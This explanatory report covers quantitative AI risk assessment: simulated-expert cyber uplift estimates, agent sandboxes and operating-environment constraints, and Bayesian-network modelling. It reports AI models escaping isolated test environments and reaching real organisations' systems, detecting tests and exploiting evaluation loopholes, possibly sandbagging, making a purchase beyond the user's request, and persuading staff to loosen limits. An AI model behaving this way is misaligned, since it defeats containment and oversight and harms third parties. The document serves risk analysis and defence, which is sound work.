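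State-of-the-art AI appears to reduce the risk in the espionage scenario and the one with ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts attributed this partly to unreliable AI tools slowing skilled attackers down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. With 30 attempts as the best guess, a range of 10 to 110 has a mean of 40, while a range of 20 to 40 has a mean of 30. If the means of all four factors fell by a quarter in this way, the estimated risk would fall by 1 − 0.75⁴, or about two-thirds, without anyone expecting AI to make attackers worse.

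The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures at this stage and offers them mainly so that other experts can find specific points to dispute.

### Language models as simulated experts

Simulated experts are attractive because they are fast and cheap. Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, and few people know enough about both AI and cybercrime to supply them.

Quarks and colleagues tested SaferAI's simulated experts before the team used them widely. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the simulated experts' estimates reflected which Cybench exercises were harder, generally showed more uplift from more capable AI, and changed sensibly when the attacker became more skilled or the target better defended. The estimates closely matched those of only one of two human panels, which is less reassuring because nobody knows which panel was right.

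In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors in the formula are quantities, so an estimator that was 70% lower on all three would put the total at 0.3³, or less than 3%, of the human figure, even if it gave the same probability of success.

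*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports broader tests, though Fritz also co-authored the cyber study, so the two studies are not fully independent. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels of simulated experts to predict AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. Panels based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about five or six percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The predictions became much worse when the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden. This is good evidence that the models use relevant information, but weaker evidence that they can estimate how many criminals will take up ransomware, for which no comparable results are published.

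They also repeated SaferAI's two elicitation studies. On the malware question from the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimate differed from one human panel's by five percentage points, less than a third of the gap between the two panels. On the ransomware quantities, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more uplift from the more capable AI systems than the human experts did, whereas SaferAI's simulated experts had predicted less. An analyst therefore cannot correct for the bias by scaling up every simulated estimate.

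One disagreement came from the wording of a question about how much a victim pays when they do pay a ransom. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level. With a human panel, finding and fixing such a mistake would have required reconvening the panel.

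The simulated panels are less diverse than they look. Before discussion, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, and discussion cut this to 0.5. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after discussion. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than five experts, and their agreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread before discussion and at disagreement between models.

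Using AI to assess the danger of AI is also circular. In the cyber study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score set the state-of-the-art level, and the same model estimated how much harm an AI with that score would enable. A language model also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, although a human expert checked part of the ranking. If language models overlook the same ways they could help a criminal, that could affect both the ranking and the uplift estimates. A model that deliberately underperformed on tests could in principle also give deliberately low estimates, though nobody has reported this in these studies.

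Despite the circularity, simulated experts are well suited to producing first drafts, checking whether a question is ambiguous, and estimating factors that barely affect the total. For the factors that matter most, a company should use several models from different developers and pay for a human panel.

### Testing the estimates

Testing a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happens is impossible for catastrophes that have not occurred, and not much easier for rare ones. If one model gives a 1% annual chance of disaster and another gives 0.1%, the probability of ten years without a disaster is 90% under the first and 99% under the second, so ten such years are only weak evidence for the second model over the first.

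Agreement between estimators is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate, because human experts, simulated experts and a second human panel may all have read the same reports and made the same mistake.

Another problem is that the nine scenarios cover only a small part of cybercrime, so their sum leaves out every attack that the team did not model. The sum is a lower bound on the total risk only if the nine estimates are not too high, and some of the assumptions push them up. The team modelled criminals as having full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, as if developers' safeguards had no effect, and left out any improvement in defences. The estimates may also count some losses twice, because one scenario covers thieves who sell stolen logins and includes the ransomware attacks that buyers carry out using those logins.

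Entirely new kinds of attack are the hardest to include. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying that by any uplift still gives zero. The analyst has to estimate the number of attempts after uplift directly.

The models also assume that attackers and defenders don't adapt. In the earlier example, suppose small firms respond to AI-assisted break-ins with better filters that cut the success rate of that step from 30% back to 20%. The annual risk drops from $78 million to $52 million. The criminals may then switch to another method, as the ransomware group Cl0p did when it moved from encrypting and stealing its victims' data towards only stealing it. A company can leave out much of this adaptation when it models a single year, but not when it reuses the same model for three years.

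*Sensitivity analysis* partly addresses these doubts. The analyst varies or fixes one input at a time and checks how much the result changes. If the plausible number of attempts runs from 10 to 110 and the plausible damage from $500,000 to $700,000, the first range changes the annual risk by a factor of 11 and the second by a factor of 1.4. The analyst should therefore spend the research budget on better estimates of the number of attempts. In the cyber study, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty.

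Sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs included in a risk model. Murray and colleagues expect that one important missing input would outweigh every other if analysts added it. Testers may fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the AI model may hide them, and either would make the risk estimates too low in every scenario at once.

Analysts can also test parts of a model when they cannot test the whole. The SaferAI team proposes publishing predictions before experiments that compare people's hacking success with and without AI. Security companies that track criminal groups could check other predictions. For example, one of the team's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the average ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. If no such rise appeared, that would count against the model. A rise would be weaker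 evidence in its favor, because AI models and criminal habits change at the same time, making it hard to tell which AI advance, if any, was responsible.

In nuclear engineering, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 drew heavy criticism, and the US nuclear regulator rejected some of its findings in 1979. But, as *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts, putting numbers on the risk made safety claims auditable, since reviewers could dispute particular data and assumptions. The comparison with AI is limited because reactor designs stay the same for decades, while an AI model may be out of use before anyone has gathered enough data to correct its risk estimate.

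For now, Murray and colleagues consider the results most useful for relative questions, such as which risk to tackle first. This is reasonable where an error affects all scenarios equally. If every estimate is double what it should be because developers' safeguards work better than assumed, the ranking stays the same. But the narrow ranges from the simulated experts lowered the estimates for some scenarios much more than for others, so a company should check for such distortions before relying even on the ranking.

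## What the operating environment consists of

Two simplifications in SaferAI's cyber models concern different operating environments. One is that criminals have full access to AI, which removes the filters and account checks around the AI system. The other is that the defences a human attacker has to get past do not change.

### The AI system's surroundings and the attacker's

An AI system's environment consists of its network connections, computing power, tools, data, credentials and memory, and the people who oversee it. A human attacker's environment consists of money, equipment, materials, access to AI and the defences of the target. Skills strictly belong to the attacker, but they are worth listing here because an attacker can now get some of them from an AI system.

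| Whose environment | Variable | Possible values | Step it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Network | None; packages only; open internet | Getting out of the sandbox |
| AI system | Computing power | One test machine; a capped cloud budget; freedom to rent more | Making many attempts, running copies |
| AI system | Tools | Text only; code execution; email and payments; machinery | Turning a plan into action |
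| AI system | Data | Invented records; records with names removed; live records | Finding something worth stealing |
| AI system | Credentials | None; a login that expires within the hour; a permanent administrator password | Logging in to the cloud account |
| AI system | Memory | Wiped after each run; kept between runs; shared among agents | Learning from blocked attempts |
| AI system | Oversight | Approval of every command; review of flagged cases; none | Going unnoticed for long enough |
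| Human attacker | Money | Personal savings; a criminal group's income; a state budget | Hiring help, repeating attempts |
| Human attacker | Skills | Novice; specialist; a team of specialists | Planning, and correcting mistakes |
| Human attacker | Equipment | Home computer; rented servers; professional laboratory | Preparing the attack |
| Human attacker | Materials | On open sale; restricted; unobtainable | Making a physical weapon |
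| Human attacker | Access to AI | A monitored public service; a stolen account; a private copy of the model | Getting help from the AI system |
| Human attacker | Target defences | Outdated software; filters and alarms; no outside connection | Breaking in, and how far the damage spreads |

The last column shows which rows an analyst can skip. Materials don't affect the theft of customer records, but they could determine whether a biological attack is possible.

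The model's environment and the attacker's environment need separate evidence, though it is easy to draw conclusions about one from the other. A team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested whether AI models could find the mistakes in biological laboratory protocols (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). A model that does this well can make up for an attacker's lack of skill, but the attacker still needs a laboratory and materials. The team could not rule out that most of the models had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks, and it wrote that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling. Cutting the model off from the internet would hardly reduce this risk, because the danger comes from what a person does with the model's text.

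The two environments can also merge. An agent with payment and email tools can hire somebody who has equipment. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) controls everything in the top half of the table, including oversight. The filters and account checks on the developer's own service then protect nobody from that attacker.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

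Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built a framework for preventing loss of control almost entirely from features of the AI system's environment. They chose this approach because they found no consensus on what a policymaker would need to know to set rules by capability: which capabilities and propensities let an AI system cause loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, and at what level each becomes dangerous.

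Researchers disagree about whether an AI system has to be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes a loss-of-control risk. Companies also set thresholds that measured different things. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Neither threshold marks the point at which people would lose control, and a threshold for one capability doesn't show what several can do in combination. A company can decide whether its agent needs internet access without resolving these questions.

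The framework has three parts:

- *Deployment context* is the combination of what the AI system is for and the specific environment in which it works. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the same army select targets share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context.
- *Affordances* are the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to the system, such as an email account.
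- *Permissions* are authorisations to use those affordances. An AI system might be able to open a social media site and read it without having permission to post.

A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and if complexity or lack of time would let it spread before anyone could respond. Stix and colleagues start their list with critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. For everything else they recommend a short set of questions, which might go like this for the coding agent:

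| Part | Questions | Possible answers for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Is this combination of use and environment high-stakes? Could a failure spread through connected systems? | Yes, if the agent writes code for training new AI models. A fault could spread if the company adds the code to its systems automatically. |
| Affordances | Does the task need this one? What could the system do with it, and what harm could follow? Could a more advanced system talk a user into granting more? | The task needs packages, but the relay forwards any traffic. An agent could persuade an engineer to open a temporary connection. |
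| Permissions | Is this the minimum for the task? Is the benefit worth the loss of human oversight? Could a more advanced system talk a user into granting more? | The agent needs only an approved list of packages. Executing commands without approval saves time, but nobody sees a bad command before it takes effect. |

The company should repeat the exercise at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

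These questions are useful mainly because an ordinary administrator can answer most of them. The analyst still has to assess capability later, because what an agent could do with the relay depends on how capable it is, and a list of possible actions drawn up for a weak model will be too short for a strong one. Asking these questions first is still worthwhile, because removing an unnecessary affordance reduces the risk at every level of capability.

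Stix and colleagues expect the approach to become harder to apply. Restrictions make an AI system less useful, so companies and governments will have growing reasons to relax them. Much more advanced systems may also be able to get round the restrictions or persuade people to lift them.

### Environment, threat source and capability

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, takes a broader approach. Its *E-T-C analysis* describes a threat as a combination of a deployment environment (E), a threat source (T) and an enabling capability (C). The framework uses these combinations to set *red lines*, which are intolerable outcomes, and *yellow lines*, which are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. Models in the green zone are fit for routine use with monitoring, those in the yellow zone require stronger safeguards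 and controlled release, and those in the red zone require a halt to development, deployment or both.

For the coding agent, E is a sandbox with a faulty relay and a readable password, T is a tendency to work around blocks, and C is skill at finding faults in networks. AI45Lab's project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a different threat source for each type of risk: outside malicious actors for misuse, a model's propensity to undermine control for loss of control, and human error or a model's misjudgement for accidents. A fourth type, systemic risk, comes from a mismatch between AI and the institutions around it. E-T-C therefore includes the propensities that Apollo's framework leaves out, which makes it more complete but harder to fill in.

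The zones do not fit the three-part analysis well. If a threat is a combination of three parts, the same model could be in the green zone at one company and the yellow zone at another, but the 2025 report assigns zones to models. In its self-replication test, an agent had to install a working copy of itself, including the model's parameters, on other machines without human supervision, and a few reasoning models reached the yellow zone. An agent can do this only if it can read the parameters and reach a machine powerful enough to run them. A company whose agent uses a model through a remote service does not store the parameters, so it has much less reason to worry about that result.

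The website lists version 1.5 as current and describes it as an incremental update. The risk-analysis report for this version, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), keeps the 2025 title and has the date 15 February 2026. The online summary, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, does not mention E-T-C, and "environment" there mostly means the computers used in a test. The cyber tests, for instance, have four settings:

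1. a single known vulnerability;
2. several machines, some of them harmless, so that the agent has to find the vulnerable ones;
3. an attack in several linked stages;
4. a target behind active defences, such as a firewall for web applications.

These settings vary the target's defences (the lower half of the table of variables) but not the agent's credentials or the people watching it. They are therefore more useful for estimating an attacker's chances of success than for assessing how well an agent can be contained.

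An analyst also can't apply one standard discount for a harder environment, because the drop in score varies by model. Between the first setting and the second, Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell only from 0.41 to 0.37. The summary is inconsistent about the fourth setting, where no model got past the defences according to the text, but three models have a score of 0.333 in the table. All of these models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

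### The components of a sandbox

"Sandbox" is nearly as loose a word as "environment". *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes five overlapping types: simulations, digital twins (virtual copies that exchange data with a real machine), security test ranges, agent-based sandboxes and regulatory sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a trial under official supervision. Its boundary is legal and administrative, and there may be no technical barrier around the AI system. A claim that a company tested its agent "in a sandbox" therefore needs a description of the boundary.

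Their definition covers any controlled environment for testing AI that has explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and recording evidence. In symbols,

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

| Symbol | Component | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| U | System under test | The agent and the model behind it |
| E | Model of the environment | A copy of the cloud account with invented records |
| B | Boundary | The edge of the sandbox, including the relay |
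| C | Inputs that testers control | The tasks and packages they choose |
| M | Monitors | The command log and a record of the relay's traffic |
| I | Interventions | The staff's switch for the relay |
| A | Artefacts | Saved logs, with the model's version and the relay's settings |
| R | Residual risk | Temporary connections that engineers may have left open |

Here E is only the imitation world that the agent sees. The operating environment in a threat model also includes the boundary, the monitors and the interventions. Keeping these parts separate helps when something goes wrong, because an unrealistic copy of the cloud account (E) and a leaking relay (B) need different repairs.

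Singh and colleagues add a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about real use is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. Suppose the company has complete logs of a thousand runs but has never tested the relay. The logs may support the claim that the agent did not try to leave in those runs, but not the claim that it couldn't have left.

The imitation also has to be convincing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the invented records look fake, the agent may behave better in the test than it would with real ones. The report also describes how models improve when they can use more computing power while producing an answer. Analysts therefore can't hold capability and propensity completely fixed while they change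 the environment, because a larger computing budget can raise capability and a detail that gives away the test can alter propensity.

### Constraints, exposures and safeguards

An *exposure* is the opposite of an environment constraint, because it gives a scenario something to use or damage. A *safeguard* is a measure somebody maintains to prevent, detect or limit harm.

Many safeguards are constraints, but an alarm is a safeguard that blocks nothing on its own. Some constraints also exist by accident. For example, if the sandbox's connection is so slow that copying the customer records would take a week, the slowness protects the records. Accidental constraints deserve particular attention because nobody is responsible for keeping them, and an engineer who upgrades the connection would have no reason to ask for a safety review.

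The published lists divide up roughly as follows:

| Source | Constraints | Exposures | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code's appendix on sources of systemic risk | None as such | Access to tools and computing power; poor infrastructure security; a vulnerable setting | Human oversight |
| Bengio and colleagues | Limits on computing power | Signs that give away a test; loopholes in evaluations | Testing before release |
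| Stix and colleagues | Affordances and permissions that the AI system lacks | Affordances and permissions that it has; connected systems | Human approval; regular review |
| Singh and colleagues | Boundary | Residual risk | Monitors; interventions |

The Code's constraints column is empty because the appendix lists what raises risk. An analyst who uses the appendix as a checklist will find what makes a setting dangerous but may not record what currently constrains a scenario. The sandbox components are a useful supplement because they require the analyst to write down the boundary. They help less with the outside world, where the Code's "vulnerable setting" might be a hospital that cannot work without its computers.

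The columns describe roles, and one item can have all three. The company's cloud account, a form of *infrastructure access*, is an example. It is a constraint because its spending cap means an agent that gets in can start only a few copies of itself. It is also an exposure, because it holds the customer records and anyone with the password can log in. It is a safeguard if the provider reports unusual logins and the company can suspend the account within minutes. Moving the records to the company's own computers would remove the exposure but might also remove the login reports.

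For *data access*, one example is the command log, which is a safeguard when the staff read it. If engineers sometimes type passwords into their commands, the log is also an exposure, because anyone who can open it can see those passwords. Denying the agent access to the log is a constraint, since the agent then can't look up which of its earlier commands set off an alarm. A threat-model entry of just "logging: yes" covers only the first role. The analyst has to ask who can read the log, who can change it and what is in it.

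### Policy, technical and physical limits

"No internet access" can describe three different arrangements. Under a *policy limit*, a rule forbids the connection, such as an instruction to the agent or a clause in the staff handbook. Under a *technical limit*, software blocks the connection, as a correctly configured relay would. Under a *physical limit*, the machine has no cable or wireless hardware to connect with.

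A policy limit fails as soon as a person or an agent ignores it. A technical limit fails through a wrong setting, a software flaw or a stolen password, so it grows weaker as agents get better at finding flaws. A physical limit usually fails because somebody changes the physical arrangement, which is slower and easier to see, but it also reduces usefulness the most. An agent with no connection still needs packages, and if engineers bring them in on portable drives, they recreate the relay by hand.

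Engineers often combine the types. Singh and colleagues describe a test of a warehouse robot in which a divided network keeps the robot's commands from reaching other machines and a guarded work area keeps people away from its arm. A safety relay trips if the gripper presses too hard.

The term "permission" can leave it unclear whether a limit is a rule or a software setting. Stix and colleagues define permissions as authorisations, which suggests a rule, but they also describe a permission as whether developers have enabled the AI system to use a capability, which suggests a software setting. The difference matters when the AI system does not follow the rule. For example, they report that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They advise narrowing an affordance through permissions, which is much more effective if software enforces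 the permissions.

The same distinction applies to a human attacker. A law against selling a dangerous material to private buyers is a policy limit, a supplier's software that rejects suspicious orders is a technical limit, and the scarcity of the material is a physical limit. AI may help an attacker write a convincing false application or find a gap in the software. It helps much less with scarcity, at least until it can help the attacker find a substitute.

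An entry in the threat model should therefore name the type of limit and who can change it. If the entry reads "No internet access (relay setting; six engineers can edit it)" rather than just "no internet access", the next analyst will know where to look.

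## Writing environment constraints into a model

An analyst who has recorded "no internet access" as a relay setting still has to decide how to treat it in the risk model. The table lists five options in order of increasing effort. All figures for the coding agent are illustrative.

| Treatment | Example | Data it needs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fixed condition | The network is closed. | A description of the constraint and some evidence that it holds | If the network stays closed, the model contains no path to a theft. |
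| Worst-case assumption | The network is open. | An estimate of the risk without the constraint | Whatever the state of the network, the risk is no higher than this. |
| Small set of alternative settings | The network is closed, open for a while, or open throughout. | A risk estimate for each setting | The risk is this high in each setting, and these safeguards help in all of them. |
| Uncertain parameter | The network has a 2% chance of being open. | Inspection records or expert estimates | The overall risk is about this high. |
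| Variable that depends on other variables | The chance depends on the relay's settings and the agent's skill. | A probability for each combination of causes | Changing one of the causes would change the risk by about this much. |

An analyst can mix these treatments in one model, for example by estimating the state of the network while treating the cloud provider's honesty as fixed. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes a similar progression for a whole analysis, with six levels. In Touzet and colleagues' summary, the first four are naming the hazard, finding the worst case, finding plausible upper bounds and making a single best estimate. The fifth is a curve showing how likely each amount of damage is, and the sixth is a family of such curves, whose spread shows how far the experts or data sources disagree.

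### Treatments without probabilities

If the analyst assumes the network is closed, the chance that a route exists is zero, and so is the modelled risk of theft. That zero is correct for a closed network, but a manager who copies it into a summary may leave out the condition.

The condition may also be false. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access.

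Every model has some fixed conditions, because nobody can estimate everything. One fixed condition in the theft model, for instance, is that nobody carries a disk out of the building. A fixed condition does little harm if the analyst writes it down and somebody checks it.

A worst-case analysis assumes the network is open, so it needs no evidence about how likely that is. Under this assumption, the event tree gave an 86% chance of at least one theft in 1,000 runs. If the cloud account held only invented records, the company could accept that figure and do nothing more. With real records it has to act, but the 86% doesn't show how urgent the repair is compared with others.

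The worst case is not always obvious. An STPA analysis, which also assumes the worst about conditions outside the system, identified an alarm that sends its messages through the relay, so a closed relay is the dangerous setting for that alarm. Worst cases also become implausible when combined. If six independent constraints each have a 2% chance of failing, the chance that all six fail is 0.02⁶, or about 6 in 100 billion.

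An analyst who cannot tell which setting is worst can model several. Suppose an engineer's temporary connection is open for 50 of the 1,000 runs. The chance of a theft is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%, compared with zero for a closed network and 86% for one open throughout. Deleting the password file helps in both open settings, whereas repairing the relay has no effect on the temporary connection. The company can therefore delete the file first without knowing how likely each setting is. It should not average the three results, because the average of 32% would treat the settings as equally likely.

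### Shared and separate chances

Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that the network is open. The risk depends on whether this chance applies once to the whole batch of 1,000 runs or separately to each run.

If all the runs use one relay, which an engineer configured once, the network is either open for all of them or closed for all of them. The chance of at least one theft is

0.02 × [1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰] ≈ 0.02 × 0.865 ≈ 1.7%.

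If a program builds a new sandbox for every run, and each has its own 2% chance of a fault, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9%.

Both cases have the same expected number of harmful runs, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.04 per batch, or about 400 over 10,000 batches. With a shared relay, they all fall in the 200 or so batches with an open network. About 173 of those batches have at least one theft, with an average of 2.3 thefts each. With separate sandboxes, the thefts are spread over about 392 batches, nearly all of which have just one.

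The shared relay makes at least one theft in a batch less likely but several thefts more likely, as do safeguards that fail for a whole batch at once. The chance of three or more thefts in a batch is about 0.65% with the shared relay and about 0.001% with separate sandboxes.

To choose between the two calculations, the analyst has to find out how the company builds its sandboxes. Records of past failures can help. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed were involved in the three incidents, and that four of the six affected the same organisation. A shared cause tends to produce this kind of clustering, but six runs are too few to confirm one.

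When harm requires several safeguards to fail, a shared cause of failure raises the risk, as it did for the two alarms that read the same log. The 2022 paper *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* models a satellite antenna in which two components share a cause of failure that has a probability of 0.108. If that cause occurs, the failure probability rises from 0.019 to 0.187 for one component and from 0.013 to 0.143 for the other. Assuming the components are otherwise independent, the chance that both fail is about 0.31%. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities would give 0.10%, a third of the correct figure.

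*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes a similar underestimate in a fault tree for a pressure tank. When events tend to happen together, the probability that at least one happens is lower than if they were independent, and the probability that all of them happen is higher. An analyst therefore cannot assume that ignoring a shared cause is cautious.

### Where the 2% comes from

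The company might have inspected 50 sandboxes and found one with an open network. With a sample this small, the 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 9%. For the shared relay, the risk of theft would then be between 0.1% and 8%.

With a shared relay, the average risk depends only on the average chance that the network is open. A full curve with a mean of 2% therefore gives the same 1.7% average risk as the single figure. The curve is still useful because it shows whether more inspections could change a decision. If the company would accept a risk of 3% but not 6%, it can't decide from the present data whether to go ahead.

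### Updating after an isolation test

Suppose an engineer now tests the shared relay from inside the sandbox by sending traffic that the relay should reject, and the relay passes. The test misses 10% of open networks and never raises a false alarm.

Out of 10,000 such sandboxes, 200 would have an open network, and the test would miss 20 of them. The other 9,800 would be closed, and all of them would pass. So 20 of the 9,820 sandboxes that pass are open, or about 0.2%. This is *Bayesian updating*, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence. As a formula:

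P(open | pass) = P(pass | open) × P(open) / P(pass) = (0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.2%.

The chance of at least one theft falls in proportion, from 1.7% to about 0.18%.

All of this improvement depends on the test's miss rate. If the engineer only checks that packages arrive, every open relay passes too, and the chance of an open network stays at 2%. To justify the 10%, someone has to plant faults and count how many the test finds. A second test helps only if it can find faults that the first one missed. Two tests with independent errors would reduce the chance to about 0.02%, but running the same script twice might leave it at 0.2%.

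The result also applies only to what the engineer tested. If each run uses a new sandbox with its own chance of a fault, a pass in one sandbox is not evidence that the next would pass. The company would have to test each sandbox or find the fault in the program that builds them.

### When the agent opens the network

So far, the state of the network has not depended on the agent. But an agent might also find a flaw in a correctly configured relay and open a route itself. Something similar happened in July 2026, when, as Anthropic notes, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment.

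Suppose that 0.1% of the agent's out-of-scope attempts open a route in a closed network. The agent makes such an attempt in 1% of runs, and the safeguards miss 20% of attempts. The added chance of a theft in 1,000 runs is then about

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

Adding this to the 0.18% left after the test gives a total remaining risk of about 0.38%. More than half of that risk comes from the agent's own skill, so even a perfect test of the relay's settings would not remove that part.

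A stronger agent would raise this part of the risk, just as it raised the relay's DREAD score. If the agent opens a route in 5% of attempts, the added risk rises from 0.2% to nearly 10%. A constraint can therefore depend on the system it constrains, which an analyst who estimates the two separately will miss.

The 0.2% figure also holds only if a new route closes after the run. If it stays open, later runs can use it too, and the added risk is about 0.65%. A company that rebuilds its sandbox after every run would avoid most of the increase.

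### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* represents such dependencies in a diagram. Each *node* is a variable with a set of possible states, and each arrow, or *edge*, runs from one variable to another that it influences. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its *parents*. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states.

The theft model needs six nodes: whether the relay has a fault (F), the test result (T), the strength of the agent (S), whether the agent makes an attempt (A), whether a route is available (R) and whether a theft occurs (H). For a single run, the probability of any combination of states is the product of one entry from each table:

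P(F, T, S, A, R, H) = P(F) × P(T | F) × P(S) × P(A) × P(R | F, S) × P(H | A, R).

The table for R, again with illustrative figures, is:

| Relay fault | Agent | Chance that an attempt finds or opens a route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Current or stronger | 100% |
| No | Current | 0.1% |
| No | Stronger | 5% |

The diagram also shows whether the runs share one chance of a fault or each have a separate one. One fault node with arrows to all 1,000 runs gives the 1.7%, while 1,000 fault nodes with one arrow each give the 3.9%.

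Analysts can also use the same network to infer causes from effects. Suppose that records have been stolen and investigators want to know whether to check the relay's settings or the agent's command log first. Before the isolation test, the probability that a fault in the settings was the cause would have been about 90%. After the relay passes the test, that probability falls to about 47%, and a route that the agent opened becomes the slightly more likely cause. A fault tree could represent the same causes, but the analyst would have to update the probabilities separately.

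*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) covers several extensions to the fault tree. Nodes can have more than two states, so a node for network access could be closed, limited to packages or open. A *noisy gate* replaces a certain outcome with a probable one. In one example, a spare supplier is available 30% of the time when part of the system is down, so the whole system fails with a probability of 0.7 instead of 1.

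The analyst can also add a small *leak* probability, 1 in 10,000 in the same example, for causes that nobody has listed. A leak of that size would barely change the total for the theft. It mainly prevents the model from producing a risk of exactly zero just because its designer could not think of a cause. The number is still a guess, but readers can see it and dispute it.

### A network for AI-enabled cyber threats

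Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI model's contribution to cybercrime becomes intolerable. They are dissatisfied with the thresholds that AI companies publish, many of which are yes-or-no cut-offs that depend on vague words such as "meaningful". The thresholds also often leave it unclear whether the company is assessing the model's raw capability or its capability in a particular environment, such as in the hands of an expert attacker.

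The team starts from a sample threshold that it wrote. A model crosses this threshold if its knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods so that either the methods outpace defences or the threat landscape shifts rapidly or dramatically. The team then breaks the threshold into smaller parts until it reaches measurable variables, using the case of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain passwords, money or access.

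The nodes cover both attack and defence. One attacking node is the AI model's command of language, and one defensive node is the quality of the technical email filter. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Each kind of node calls for different evidence:

| Side | Variable | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Realistic messages | Capability tests; attempts to get past the model's refusals |
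| Attack | Automated infrastructure | Tests of planning and tool use; prices of criminal AI services |
| Attack | Volume of phishing | Historical counts; studies of how many more people could carry out attacks |
| Defence | Detection of realistic messages | Tests of filters against AI-written content |
| Defence | Response to personalised attacks | Loss of filter accuracy; results of staff training |
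| Defence | Limits on volume | Refusal rates; the cost of a defence and the chance that organisations apply it properly |

The defensive nodes can greatly change the result. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, AI-written messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI filter caught about 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

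Suppose that the filter catches 97% of the AI-written messages and that the ones it misses are as persuasive as the rest. The share of messages that lead to a click then falls from 54% to 0.54 × 0.03, or about 1.6%. If only half of the targeted organisations have installed the filter, the overall figure is about 28%, so the spread of the filter matters as much as its accuracy. The 1.6% is also probably too low, because a message that gets past the filter may be more likely than average to deceive a person.

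Experts can supply probabilities where data is missing. The analyst treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, and uses a larger number when the expert is more confident. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a sandbox has an open network at 2%, and the analyst gives this the weight of 50 inspections that found one fault. If the company then inspects 150 sandboxes and finds no faults, the combined estimate is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Readers can see how much the expert's estimate affects the result, but the analyst still has to justify the weight of 50.

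The final node represents the threshold, and its states might be low, medium, high and intolerable. When an AI model gets a new test score, the developer enters the score and sees how the probability of "intolerable" changes. A sensitivity analysis can also show which improvement in AI would be most dangerous or which defence would help most. Jackson and colleagues leave open what probability should trigger a pause or extra safeguards, because they think society rather than statistics should define intolerable risk.

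The proposal is still mostly a plan. The phishing diagram has no worked probabilities, and the team acknowledges that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. Even good historical data may be hard to use. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025, but ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022, so AI chatbots can't explain the whole increase. The team also warns that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

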